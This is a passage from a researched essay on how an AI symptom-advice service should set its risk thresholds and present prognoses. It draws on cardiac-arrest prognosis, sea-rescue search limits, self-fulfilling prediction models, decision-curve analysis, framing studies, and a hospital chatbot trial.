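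The European guidelines on prognosis after cardiac arrest fit this reasoning, although they don't state a cost ratio. They require two signs from a short list before doctors forecast a poor outcome. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* sets out the list, which includes pupils and corneas that don't react, certain patterns of brain activity, a raised blood marker of nerve damage, and widespread injury on a brain scan.

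Each sign rarely predicts a poor outcome for a patient who would have recovered, but it also misses many patients who won't recover. In *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a 2026 review of the timing of these signs, absent pupil and corneal reflexes have a false-positive rate of 0% in most studies but identify only about 20% of patients with poor outcomes. The most ominous patterns of brain activity identify fewer of those patients as time passes, from about half at 12 hours to only about 20% at 36 hours. Doctors still have to wait, because sedatives and cold can produce the same signs in a brain that will recover.

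Even in combination, the signs do not identify many of the patients who will have poor outcomes. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* tested an earlier version of the European procedure in two patient groups. The procedure produced no false positives but identified only 58.2% of the patients with poor outcomes in one group and 60.2% in the other. About 40 of every 100 patients who will do badly therefore stay on treatment without a firm forecast.

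We can use the formula to check whether the strict rule misses too many patients. Suppose a looser rule identified all 100 but also stopped treatment for one patient who would have recovered. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it would save 40 units and lose 100, so the strict rule is better. According to *The neurological phoenix*, the 2025 guidelines also formally recognise an "indeterminate" outcome for unclear cases, which calls for prolonged observation. An AI adviser needs an equivalent, because a system that can only answer "good" or "poor" will have to give these patients one of those two answers.

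Sea rescue also favours hopeful advice. When someone is missing in cold water, a commander must eventually decide when to stop searching, and a person who is still alive at that point will probably die. Models estimate survival time from the water temperature and the person's build and clothing. *Lost at sea* (Massey, Leach and colleagues, 2017) gives a median of 4.8 to 7.7 hours for a lightly clothed swimmer at 15 °C, depending on the model. A commander who stopped at the median would be abandoning someone with an even chance of still being alive. The paper also reports that rescuers who know about a person's build, clothing or supplies may extend the predicted time up to tenfold.

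The main case is Rob Hewitt, a navy diving instructor who survived 75 hours adrift off New Zealand in 2006, in water of 16–17 °C. He was large and fit, and wore a thick wetsuit. His survival is good evidence that the median can badly mislead in a single case, but weaker evidence that long searches work, because the organised search failed to find him and navy friends spotted him by chance.

A search can succeed only if the person is alive and can be found. Suppose a missing sailor has a 20% chance of being alive, and the next flight has a 5% chance of finding him if he is. The flight then has a 1% chance of saving him. That chance shrinks with time even if he is strong, because currents widen the area to cover. Turner, Lewandowski and colleagues (2009), in *Recommendations for the U.S. Coast Guard Survival Prediction Tool*, found that commanders might suspend a search when the next sortie's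 chance of success fell to a few percent, or perhaps below 1%. These action thresholds are much like the one for the patient in a coma, and hospitals and coastguards arrived at them separately.

Turner and colleagues also proposed an upper limit on how long to search. They fitted a curve to twelve of the longest known survival times in the water and added a margin for still longer ones. The limit in hours is 5.75 × e^(0.1*T*), where *T* is the water temperature in degrees Celsius. That gives about 26 hours at 15 °C and about 70 hours at 25 °C. Hewitt's was the only known survival in the water that lay above the curve.

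Searching past such a limit tires crews and exposes them to bad weather that can kill them too. Command centre staff told Turner and colleagues that they often searched longer when the press or a politician took an interest, and admitted that these extra searches had not succeeded. A low threshold can justify a long search for someone who may still be alive, but not another day of flying mainly to show that an effort is being made.

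### Predictions that make themselves true

Turner and colleagues noticed that records of survival at sea don't show how much longer the people rescued alive would have survived in the water. If a coastguard always stopped searching after 24 hours, its records would include almost nobody alive at 48 hours, and a model trained on those records would appear to justify stopping at 24.

A pessimistic prediction in intensive care can create its own evidence more directly, because a death that follows the withdrawal of treatment is recorded as a correct forecast. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it. It could affect a large number of deaths. *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2026 paper on forecasting after cardiac arrest, reports that most deaths from the resulting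 brain injury follow a decision to withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis.

Most of those patients may well have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates prophecies that change an outcome from those that change only how the outcome comes about. In the second kind, a patient who would have died on Friday dies on Tuesday, after doctors remove the ventilator. The forecast was right, but nobody can tell him apart from a patient who would have woken up if the ventilator had stayed on, so doctors can't learn from either death.

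In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that a prediction model can become more accurate even when its use harms patients. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

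Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's score. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and that everyone used to receive radiotherapy. Sixty of the slow group and 40 of the fast group lived six months. Under the new policy, the slow group does as well as before, but only 20 of the fast group live six months, so 20 people lose months of life.

A common measure of how well a model tells patients apart is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting half. In this example, that measure rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model appears to have improved, but the measure rose because using the model made patients with poor prospects do even worse.

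Checking calibration would help in this case, but a beneficial model would fail the same check. The model predicted that 40% of the fast group would survive, and only 20% did. If doctors had responded to the 40% forecast with a better treatment and 60% had survived, the model would have been just as badly calibrated. In the simple setting they studied, van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has done nothing useful, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where the treatment had no effect.

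Their proof covers only one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and hospitals that had previously treated either everyone or no one, and the experiments behind it used simulated patients. Even so, harm appeared in the simulations without extreme treatment effects, so it is hard to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity. Regardless of these details, designers can't use accuracy after launch to establish that a prediction tool helps the people it is used on.

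Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the tool to some doctors at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors don't have it. A cheaper remedy is to change what the system learns from. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. A weakness of learning from those patients is that doctors may have kept treating them because they looked stronger than the forecast implied.

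Without such a remedy, a fixed cutoff can stay in use after the facts behind it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses a patient an artificial lung if a model puts the chance of survival below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that cutoff. Artificial lungs later improve, perhaps enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital never finds out because it no longer offers them the treatment.

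The symptom-advice service mostly avoids this problem as long as it estimates what the man has now, because telling him to stay at home doesn't cause a blocked artery. If it estimated his chance of being alive in a month, its advice would affect the outcome it was predicting. The service's difficulty is mainly missing records. Hospitals diagnose the people it sends in, but it may never hear again from those it told to wait.

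When setting the threshold, a designer should consider whether each kind of error can be discovered. Doctors find out when they have continued treatment in vain, but not when they have stopped it too early. If a system can't discover one kind of error, its estimate of how often it makes that error deserves less trust, and the designer has reason to leave a wide margin against it.

### Why not raise the estimate instead?

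Suppose the service sends people to hospital when their estimated risk reaches 10%, and its designer wants to send them at 2% instead. She could lower the threshold, or she could keep it and inflate the estimates, multiplying everyone's odds by about 5.4 so that a true 2% becomes 10%. The same people would go to hospital either way. Inflating the estimates would turn the man's 4% into about 18%, but he would go in both cases.

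The two methods have different effects once someone uses the number for another purpose. Imagine a woman who also has a 4% risk, but who is alone with three small children and two hours from a hospital. A needless trip would be much harder on her than on the man. She might reasonably decide to go at once if her risk were 10%, but at 4% to call a nurse and find someone to mind the children first. If the service reports 4% and advises her to go, she can disagree with the advice and still use the estimate. If it reports 18%, she can't make her own decision, because the service has adjusted the number to suit someone else's circumstances without telling her.

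An inflated risk estimate could also mislead a dispatcher with one free ambulance. If the service has inflated the man's risk to 18% and another caller's risk is accurately estimated at 12%, the dispatcher will send the ambulance to the man, even though the other caller is at greater risk. The wet bias misled the builder in the same way.

An inflated estimate can also lead people to correct it, or to inflate it again. The Coast Guard command centres that Turner and colleagues interviewed didn't trust their software's survival times, so they searched for 150% to 200% of the predicted time, and then often until the next sunset. For the replacement software, Turner and colleagues proposed assuming that people die at a body temperature of 25 °C instead of 28 °C, partly because this added a further margin of safety. In their tests, the change lengthened predicted survival by between 3.5 and more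 than 14 hours. They said the new tool would succeed if its users stopped adding their own margins. If users kept adding them, the margins would multiply. For example, if a modeller adds a third to 30 hours and a commander doubles the result, they arrive at 80 hours, a figure neither of them chose.

The Coast Guard still builds some optimism into its estimate. Soundings, a boating magazine, reports that its current program leaves out drowning, the most likely cause of death, and assumes that the missing person has stayed afloat. This does less harm than it might because the program is used for one decision, which involves one kind of error, and the people making that decision can know what the program omits. A chatbot's 4% figure has none of those protections. A frightened man, his daughter and an emergency doctor may each use it to make a different decision.

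### When people disagree about the costs

The figure of 50 is a judgement, and another designer could defend 20 or 200. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, argues that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications, and that nobody can measure them.

Any risk threshold for sending people to hospital implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a needless visit, even if the designer never states it. A 10% threshold, for example, means treating a miss as nine times as bad. But many disagreements about this ratio don't change the advice. For the man at 4%, the break-even ratio is 96 to 4, or 24, so designers who favour ratios of 30, 50 and 200 would all send him to hospital. They disagree only about people at lower risk, so they should focus their debate on those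 cases.

A good way to find someone's ratio is to ask how many people they would send to hospital to catch one emergency. Anyone who answers 51 accepts 50 needless visits for each emergency caught, which puts their threshold for sending someone at about a 2% chance of an emergency.

Decision-curve analysis extends this approach to a whole group of people. It compares ways of deciding across a range of thresholds, by calculating the net benefit of each:

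Net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of people, *t* is the threshold, TP (true positives) is the number of people in danger whom the system sends in, and FP (false positives) is the number it sends in needlessly. The last term converts needless visits into the same unit as emergencies caught. At a ratio of 50 to 1, it equals 1/50, so 50 needless visits cancel out one emergency caught.

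In the Alkmaar telephone triage, the protocol rated all 13 callers with acute coronary syndrome as urgent, along with 218 of the 267 callers without it. The table compares the protocol with sending everyone to hospital and sending no one, per 1,000 callers, assuming that every urgent rating leads to a hospital visit.

| Threshold | A miss counts as | Protocol | Send everyone | Send no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
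| 1% | 99 needless visits | 38.6 | 36.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 50 needless visits | 30.9 | 27.4 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 needless visits | 5.5 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 needless visits | −40.1 | −59.5 | 0 |

At 2%, the protocol catches about 46 emergencies per 1,000 callers and causes about 779 needless visits. Subtracting the equivalent of 15.6 emergencies for those visits leaves 30.9. A decision curve plots these columns against the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling its axes "benefit" and "preference", because the threshold expresses what someone cares about. People with different preferences can read the same graph at different points. In Alkmaar, anyone with a threshold below about 5.6% should prefer the protocol to sending no one.

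The protocol's advantage over sending everyone is fragile. It spares 49 of the 280 callers a needless visit. If one missed heart attack counts as much as 50 needless visits, a single miss would have outweighed that benefit, and with only 13 cases, the absence of a miss may be luck. A designer who saw only that the protocol caught every case and reduced visits by a sixth would probably greatly overestimate its safety.

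Net benefit can also settle a choice between models when accuracy measures can't. *Decision curve analysis* (2023) describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One was better at telling patients apart, scoring 0.67 against 0.61 on the same measure as in the radiotherapy example, but its probabilities were somewhat off. A doctor can't tell from either fact which model to use, but net benefit combines them by counting the decisions each model would lead to. However, the calculation takes the outcomes as given, so it can't reveal a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it treats every needless visit as equally harmful.

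### Crowded hospitals, and harms without numbers

A needless visit to the emergency department does more harm when the department is busy. The first person a chatbot sends there on a quiet Tuesday delays nobody, but the fiftieth on a winter Saturday may delay someone who is having a stroke. A single doctor can ignore this effect, but the designers of a chatbot with millions of users can't, because its advice may be the reason the department is full. False alarms may also do harm later, because people who have had several may ignore the next warning.

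Crowding belongs in C(false alarm). At 50 to 1, the man should stay at home only if C(false alarm) is more than about 2.1 times what the designer first assumed. For crowding alone to raise it that much, one in every 46 needless visits would have to harm another patient as badly as a missed emergency. That rate seems high for an ordinary night, though a hospital might reach it during an epidemic. For a user whose risk is 2.1%, a much smaller effect would be enough to change the advice.

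So the objection is weak for chest pain with a 4% risk, but strong for the many users whose risk is near the threshold. For them, a cheaper check is often better than changing the threshold. If a telephone nurse or an all-night clinic could identify nearly all the real emergencies at a fifth of the cost of a hospital visit, that check would be worth using for anyone with a risk above about 0.4%.

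Some harms are hard to express as a ratio. A daughter may spend three weeks beside a ventilator, or spend years wondering if she agreed to stop treatment too soon. People do weigh such harms against the chance of saving a life, even if they hate to say at what rate. Someone who believed that no number of weeks beside a ventilator could outweigh a life would have to set the threshold at zero. The symptom-advice service would then send in everyone with even a minor symptom, and no family could ever stop treatment.

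The stronger version of the objection is that a designer who weighs a patient's life against a stranger's wait for a bed is treating two people's losses as though they belonged to one person. That is a moral claim, and the designer can't justify it with arithmetic. The designer also can't know what counts as recovery for a particular patient. Suppose the best the woman in the coma could now recover to is a life in which she can't recognise her family, and she had told her daughter, clearly and more than once, that she would rather die than live that way. For her, continuing treatment may be the worse error. Someone who had never met her chose the 100 to 1 ratio, and a system that applies it without asking about her wishes can recommend the wrong thing even if its estimate is perfect.

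## How people respond to hopeful and sober presentation

Even good advice protects the man with chest pain only if he understands it and acts on it. Researchers studied how people respond to hopeful and sober wording from doctors, and to alarms that give false warnings or miss real dangers. They did this long before anyone ran similar experiments with AI advisers.

### Survival figures and mortality figures

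In an experiment on framing, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people lived. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 lived through the operation and recovery, 68 were alive after one year, and 34 after five. Of 100 who had radiation, all lived through the treatment, 77 were alive after one year, and 22 after five. Others read the same figures as deaths, for example that 10 of 100 people died during or soon after surgery.

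In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of people who read about survival preferred radiation to surgery, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a quarter of people chose a treatment they would have rejected after reading the other version. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero feels like a larger gain than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The wording influenced experienced doctors at least as much as patients.

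A hopeful and a sober version of the same figures can both be true, and readers can work out one from the other, but they rarely do so unprompted. This is a problem for designers who hope to avoid framing by giving only the figures.

An obvious remedy is to give both versions, but readers may not end up halfway between the two, because death figures seem to have most of their effect when they appear alone. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival figures, with or without mortality figures, leaned towards surgery more than people who saw only mortality figures. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a similar result for a choice between a more effective treatment and a less toxic one. Readers of the negative version found the more effective treatment less desirable than readers of the positive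 or mixed versions did.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the decision. *Describing treatment effects to patients* (Moxey and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 40 experiments and found that people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures rather than mortality figures. (The ratio of the percentages above, 82% to 56%, is similar at 1.46.) The effect was less clear for vaccination and health habits, and weaker in better-designed studies and in studies of real decisions.

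Later reviews also found small or inconsistent effects. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found that describing the same fact positively or negatively made little or no difference to how persuasive a message was. In messages about treatment, describing the harms of not acting may have been more persuasive than describing the benefits of acting, but results differed between studies for reasons the reviewers couldn't identify.

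*The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, a meta-analysis of messages to inactive adults, found that the choice between gain and loss wording shifted intentions to exercise by 0.10 standard deviations and exercise itself by 0.15, differences small enough to be due to chance. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* reviewed 19 studies and also found no clear effect.

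A plausible explanation is that the lung-cancer choice was a dilemma between a risk of dying now and a better chance of long life, so a change of wording could sway people. People who read a leaflet about exercise already know what it will recommend. The man with chest pain is between these cases, because he may suspect that he ought to go to hospital but is also looking for a reason not to.

Replacing "96% chance that it isn't your heart" with "4% chance that it is" might therefore change very few users' decisions, and a designer shouldn't expect it to change a quarter of them. The direction of the lung-cancer result is still a reason for care, because the survival figures made people more willing to accept an immediate risk of death. For the man, waiting carries the immediate risk, and hopeful figures could make him more willing to wait.

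### What patients believe, and what they choose

In 1998 the oncologist Jane Weeks and colleagues reported on 917 people in hospital with advanced lung or colon cancer. Patients who thought they would live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of preferring life-extending treatment to comfort care, compared with patients who saw at least a 10% chance of dying within that time. Many of the hopeful patients overestimated their chances. Those who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to receive aggressive care, but they didn't live longer after the researchers adjusted for how ill they were.

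The study can't show that optimism caused the preference. A man's determination to fight his cancer may lead him both to choose aggressive treatment and to expect to survive. Still, it is hard to call a choice informed when it rests on a belief the patient's doctor doesn't share.

Weeks and colleagues (2012) asked 1,193 patients with metastatic lung or colorectal cancer how likely their chemotherapy was to cure them. For nearly all of them, the right answer was "not at all likely", but 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer didn't give that answer. In *Discussions of Life Expectancy and Changes in Illness Understanding*, Epstein and colleagues (2016) describe these patients as believing that chemotherapy was meant to cure them. That slightly overstates the finding, since patients who answered "a little likely" also counted as mistaken.

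The third of patients who rated their doctors' communication most highly had 1.9 times the odds of being mistaken, compared with the third who rated it lowest. Perhaps they liked their doctors because the doctors were encouraging, or perhaps hopeful people give higher ratings. Either way, a designer who judges a system's advice by user ratings could end up selecting for conversations that leave people misinformed.

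Patients can misunderstand their prognosis even after an appointment that is mainly about bad news. *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients* describes interviews with 90 patients immediately after an appointment about their disease progressing or their condition worsening. Of these patients, 73% put their chance of cure above 50%. Nearly 88% wanted their oncologist to tell them their prognosis, but only 35% of those said they had heard anything about it that day.

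A pessimistic statement from the doctor seems to narrow the gap between the patient's view of the chance of cure and the doctor's. Robinson, Alexander and colleagues (*Patient–oncologist communication in advanced cancer*, 2008) counted the optimistic, pessimistic and uncertain statements in recorded consultations with 141 patients, and later compared each patient's view with the oncologist's. Patients were more likely to agree with an oncologist who had made at least one pessimistic statement. Optimistic and uncertain statements made no clear difference.

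This pattern makes sense if most patients arrive hopeful, because they would then learn more from a pessimistic remark than from an optimistic one. But oncologists may also speak more bleakly to patients who are visibly declining, and those patients may have other evidence that they won't recover. For designers, the study still suggests that leaving out bad news misled patients more than including encouragement did.

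Other studies also suggest that plain disclosure helps people understand. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies. All five that measured patients' understanding found it was better in those who had heard their prognosis. In the largest, which followed 590 patients, those who recalled a doctor's estimate of their life expectancy were less likely to overestimate it by more than two years.

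However, one conversation may not be enough. Epstein and colleagues followed 178 patients whom oncologists expected to die within six months. Understanding improved among those who had recently discussed their prognosis, but not among those who had discussed it only earlier.

### Two scripts for the same prognosis

The COPE trial is a rare experiment that varied only the presentation and kept the facts the same. Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, showed two videos to 220 parents whose babies had been born very small at a hospital in Mainz, Germany. In both, an actor playing a doctor tells a couple that their premature baby has had a severe brain bleed. The baby has a 50% chance of surviving and, if she survives, a 50% chance of being impaired, so her chance of surviving unimpaired is one in four.

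The optimistic doctor gave the chances of survival and of survival without impairment, while the pessimistic one gave the risks of death and of impaired survival. Each doctor's manner matched the words. According to the trial's protocol, *The COPE-Trial* (2021), both scripts contained the same number of empathic statements and ended with the same promise that the doctor wouldn't abandon the family. In it, the researchers predicted that more parents would prefer the pessimistic version.

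89% of parents preferred the optimistic video. After seeing only one video, parents who had watched the optimistic version rated the doctor's compassion at 34 on a scale from 5 to 50, against 15 for the pessimistic version. They also felt better informed and better prepared to make decisions. Few parents seem to have wanted a wholly optimistic prognosis, though. Asked how optimistic a prognosis should be, from 1 to 7, those who preferred the optimistic video gave an average of 4.7, and those who preferred the pessimistic one gave 3.8.

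The optimistic video also helped parents remember the chance of survival. Their odds of correctly recalling that it was 50% were four times as high as those of parents who saw the pessimistic video. Parents who misremembered the figure mostly thought survival was less likely than it was. Any improvement in accuracy about impairment could be due to chance, and parents who got that wrong mostly thought impairment was less likely than it was.

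These results seem to conflict with the recorded cancer consultations, in which only pessimistic statements helped. The difference may be that the optimistic doctor in Mainz stated the odds as plainly as the pessimistic one did, while a doctor in an ordinary consultation may say something encouraging and never state the odds. If so, designers can frame advice hopefully without misleading people about the odds, as long as the advice states them.

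People can recall a number correctly and still feel differently about it depending on how it was framed. Parents who saw the optimistic video thought the prognosis was more favourable (3.2 out of 7, against 2.5) and had more hope for the baby's future. Neither score is wrong, because nobody can say how favourable a 50% chance of survival should feel. If the parents then had to decide whether to continue intensive care, the doctor's choice of script could affect their decision.

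Participants in the trial didn't have to make any decisions, so it doesn't show which script leads to better ones. They also had reason to welcome optimism, since all had a child who had survived and an average of six years had passed since their own time in intensive care. Bereaved parents might have judged the optimistic doctor more harshly. Only 220 of the 906 eligible parents contributed results.

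### Distress and hope after bad news

Parents became about equally anxious whichever video they saw first. On a scale from 5 to 20, anxiety rose from 7.3 to 13.1 among those who saw the optimistic version first and from 7.6 to 13.7 among those who saw the pessimistic version first, so the news itself seems to have caused nearly all of the increase. Anxiety then fell to 11.2 among parents who saw the optimistic video second, and stayed about the same among those who saw the pessimistic video second.

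In two other experiments that van der Velden and colleagues reviewed, healthy women showed physical signs of stress when they watched a doctor tell a patient that her cancer was incurable. Some of the women also heard the doctor give extra reassurance about support. In the study of 50 women that measured skin responses, those who heard the reassurance calmed down faster and remembered more. In the study of 60 women that measured heartbeats, those who heard it perceived more empathy and support but didn't remember more. The doctor could give this reassurance without a better prognosis because it was about the help the doctor would provide.

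The longer-term findings are more mixed. Among the 590 patients with advanced cancer, those who recalled hearing an estimate of their life expectancy were no more likely to be depressed or anxious than the others, and they rated their relationship with their doctor about the same. In a study of 86 men with advanced cancer, those who reported full discussions of life expectancy had fewer symptoms of depression. But when the researchers used the oncologists' reports instead, men who thought their prognosis was poor were more anxious after a full discussion.

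Most research on disclosing a prognosis compares patients who had that conversation with patients who didn't. Doctors may avoid the subject with patients who already seem fragile, and calmer patients may ask more questions, so the comparison could make disclosure look safer than it is. Researchers can't ethically fix this by randomly withholding prognoses from real patients. The evidence suggests that candour doesn't usually cause lasting harm, but it can't rule out harm to a minority of patients.

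A bleak prognosis doesn't necessarily take away hope, either. *Communicating Effectively in Pediatric Cancer Care* (Blazin, Cecchini and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which parents of children with cancer who received more information about prognosis reported more hope from those conversations, even when the prognosis was poor. Parents could also state their child's prognosis accurately and still hope for a cure, which suggests that doctors don't have to argue them out of that hope.

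False hope can cause emotional harm. Koenig Kellas, Castle and colleagues (2017), in *Communicatively Constructing the Bright and Dark Sides of Hope*, interviewed ten people who had cared for a relative dying of cancer. Half had hoped for a cure until the end or close to it. One woman, Michelle, kept urging her mother to stay positive and continue chemotherapy. Her mother privately told Michelle's husband that she was exhausted and was doing it for her daughter. Another woman, Sylvia, wanted to talk to her husband about dying but kept quiet to avoid discouraging him. The other half came to hope for something else, such as a painless death, and described more acceptance and more time given to family. Ten interviews are too few to show how common either experience is, but they show a harm that a questionnaire on the patient's mood could easily miss.

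### False alarms, misses and crying wolf

Unlike a prognosis, an emergency warning is mainly meant to get someone to act. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes two ways of trusting an alarm: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on when it is silent. A woman complies with her smoke alarm when she leaves the building after it goes off, and relies on it when she sleeps without checking the kitchen. False alarms would presumably reduce compliance, while missed emergencies would reduce reliance.

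In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students carry out a tracking task while watching a simulated system for faults, with help from an automated alarm that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they hurt overall performance more, possibly because everybody notices a false alarm, while a busy person may never find out about a miss.

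For a symptom-advice chatbot, complying means going to hospital when it says to go, and relying means staying at home when it says waiting is safe. If the students' behaviour carries over, people may also distrust a chatbot that sends too many people to hospital when it correctly tells them to stay at home. They would go anyway, so the chatbot's ability to recognise mild cases would not reduce the hospital's workload. But the students faced a long run of alarms in a single session, and most people don't use medical advice that way.

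Researchers disagree about whether false alarms outside the laboratory lead people to ignore true warnings, known as the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Unlike the man with chest pain, controllers can check a warning by looking at the aircraft on their screens, and many had already redirected the aircraft before the alert.

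Tornado warnings are a closer comparison, since the public can't easily check those either. Simmons and Sutter (2009) estimated that American tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But when Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took protective action, and residents' beliefs about the rate didn't match the real one.

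The casualty study measured the most important outcome, but it couldn't show why people died, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties. The survey covered behaviour directly but relied on people's own accounts of it. It also complicates the cry-wolf explanation, because people who don't know how often warnings are false can hardly be adjusting to the exact rate. They might still react to one or two false alarms they remember well.

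LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which people used a forecast and an automated recommendation to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both. This supports keeping the estimate separate from the advice. A person who knows that the chance was 4% has less reason to think the warning was a mistake when nothing happens.

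The risk that users will start ignoring warnings probably depends on how often they get them. A man who asks about chest pain once in ten years has little chance to learn that most such warnings are false alarms. A woman with panic attacks who describes the same tight chest every week could receive fifty warnings in a year, and could reasonably stop listening. The designer would help her more by having the system ask better questions about what has changed since last week than by making the warning more frightening.

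### Stories of surviving a suicidal crisis

Despair adds to the risk of suicide, so hopeful content may protect people directly. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who plans to end his life until three boys remind him of another way out. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, a public health researcher in Vienna, and colleagues used the name in 2010 after studying 497 Austrian media reports about suicide. Suicide rates tended to fall after reports about people who had suicidal thoughts but didn't act on them, and to rise after repeated reports of the same suicide.

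Media coverage and suicide rates can move together for many reasons, so randomised trials offer better evidence. In 2022 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled trials in which some participants saw a story about someone getting through a suicidal crisis and others saw unrelated material. Among already vulnerable participants, the stories reduced suicidal thoughts by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the unrelated material. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help. The benefit was small, the trials mostly measured it soon afterwards, and they had far too few participants to detect a change in deaths.

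These stories give people a different kind of hope than a survival figure does. They describe how bad the crisis was and how someone came through it, which gives the reader something to try, without claiming that the reader is safe. The trials give a designer some reason to include accounts of recovery in advice for a suicidal user, but no reason to tell that user that everything will be fine, or to wait before directing someone in immediate danger to help.

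### Differences between people and situations

Researchers know little about who responds best to which presentation. The studies in van der Velden and colleagues' review rarely tested the same personal characteristic twice. In one, 126 patients with metastatic cancer rated ways of delivering a prognosis. Thirty percent found statistics about life expectancy hopeful, 32% found them not hopeful, and the rest were neutral. Older and more anxious patients found a confident, supportive doctor especially encouraging. In *Willingness and influencing factors of herpes zoster vaccination intention among Chinese residents*, messages about the benefits of a shingles vaccine did slightly better than messages about the dangers of going without it, but the difference varied with gender, education and knowledge of the disease.

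Such differences are a weak basis for guessing how to speak to someone. *Determinants of patient–oncologist prognostic discordance in advanced cancer* (Gramling, Fiscella and Xing, 2016) found that most patients were more optimistic about their prognosis than their oncologists were. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the two disagreed in 95% of cases when the patient wasn't white and 65% when the patient was, and that patients who disagreed rarely knew it. The gap might come from how oncologists spoke, what patients felt able to ask, or different reasons to trust a forecast. Bleaker wording for non-white users would address none of these. Blazin and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask families what they already know, give the information they want, and then ask what they have understood, an approach that could reveal a misunderstanding in any user.

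The situation probably matters more than the person's personality. A couple with a baby in intensive care may have days to take in a prognosis, so a doctor can discuss the odds again after the first shock has passed. The man with chest pain may have only minutes, so he needs to be told to call an ambulance first, even if a second, more hopeful message would calm him as it calmed the parents in Mainz.

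Even when there is time to ask people what they want to know, the answer may still upset them. In an experiment with 104 women, about half of whom had or had survived breast cancer, those who habitually seek detailed information became more anxious and uncertain after seeing explicit survival figures than those who don't. In another study, 50 Austrian patients with advanced lung cancer chose how much to hear. Those who asked for cure rates or survival times reported more distress than those who declined, but they were no more confused and no less satisfied with the consultation. A designer who measured only distress would have withheld the figures from these patients, even though they had asked for them and didn't seem to regret it.

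## What happens when an AI adviser is cautious or encouraging

In June 2025, a public hospital in Sichuan, China, began offering randomly selected patients a chatbot to consult before they saw a doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 10,000 outpatient visits with and without access to it. The study measured prescriptions and tests in hospital records, whereas most experiments on how doctors word a prognosis measured what people would choose in an imagined case.

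### A chatbot before the appointment

The hospital's doctors see about 900 outpatients a day, for roughly nine minutes each, and many of the patients are farmers with little experience of AI. Anyone who booked online with one of 117 doctors had a 50% chance of receiving a link to the chatbot, usually about a day before the visit. The chatbot asked about symptoms, gave general medical information, and displayed a reminder that clinical decisions should follow the doctor's advice. Patients used it before 998 (17.1%) of the 5,828 visits for which the hospital offered it.

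The chatbot was very cautious about medicines. It gave a warning in 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, and 69.7% of its mentions of other medicines. But it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. It also brought up medicines and tests far more often than patients did. Patients mentioned medicines in 11.4% of exchanges, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.9% of its replies.

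Doctors then prescribed less often and ordered tests more often for patients who had access. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from about 87%, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from about 23%. Total spending didn't clearly change.

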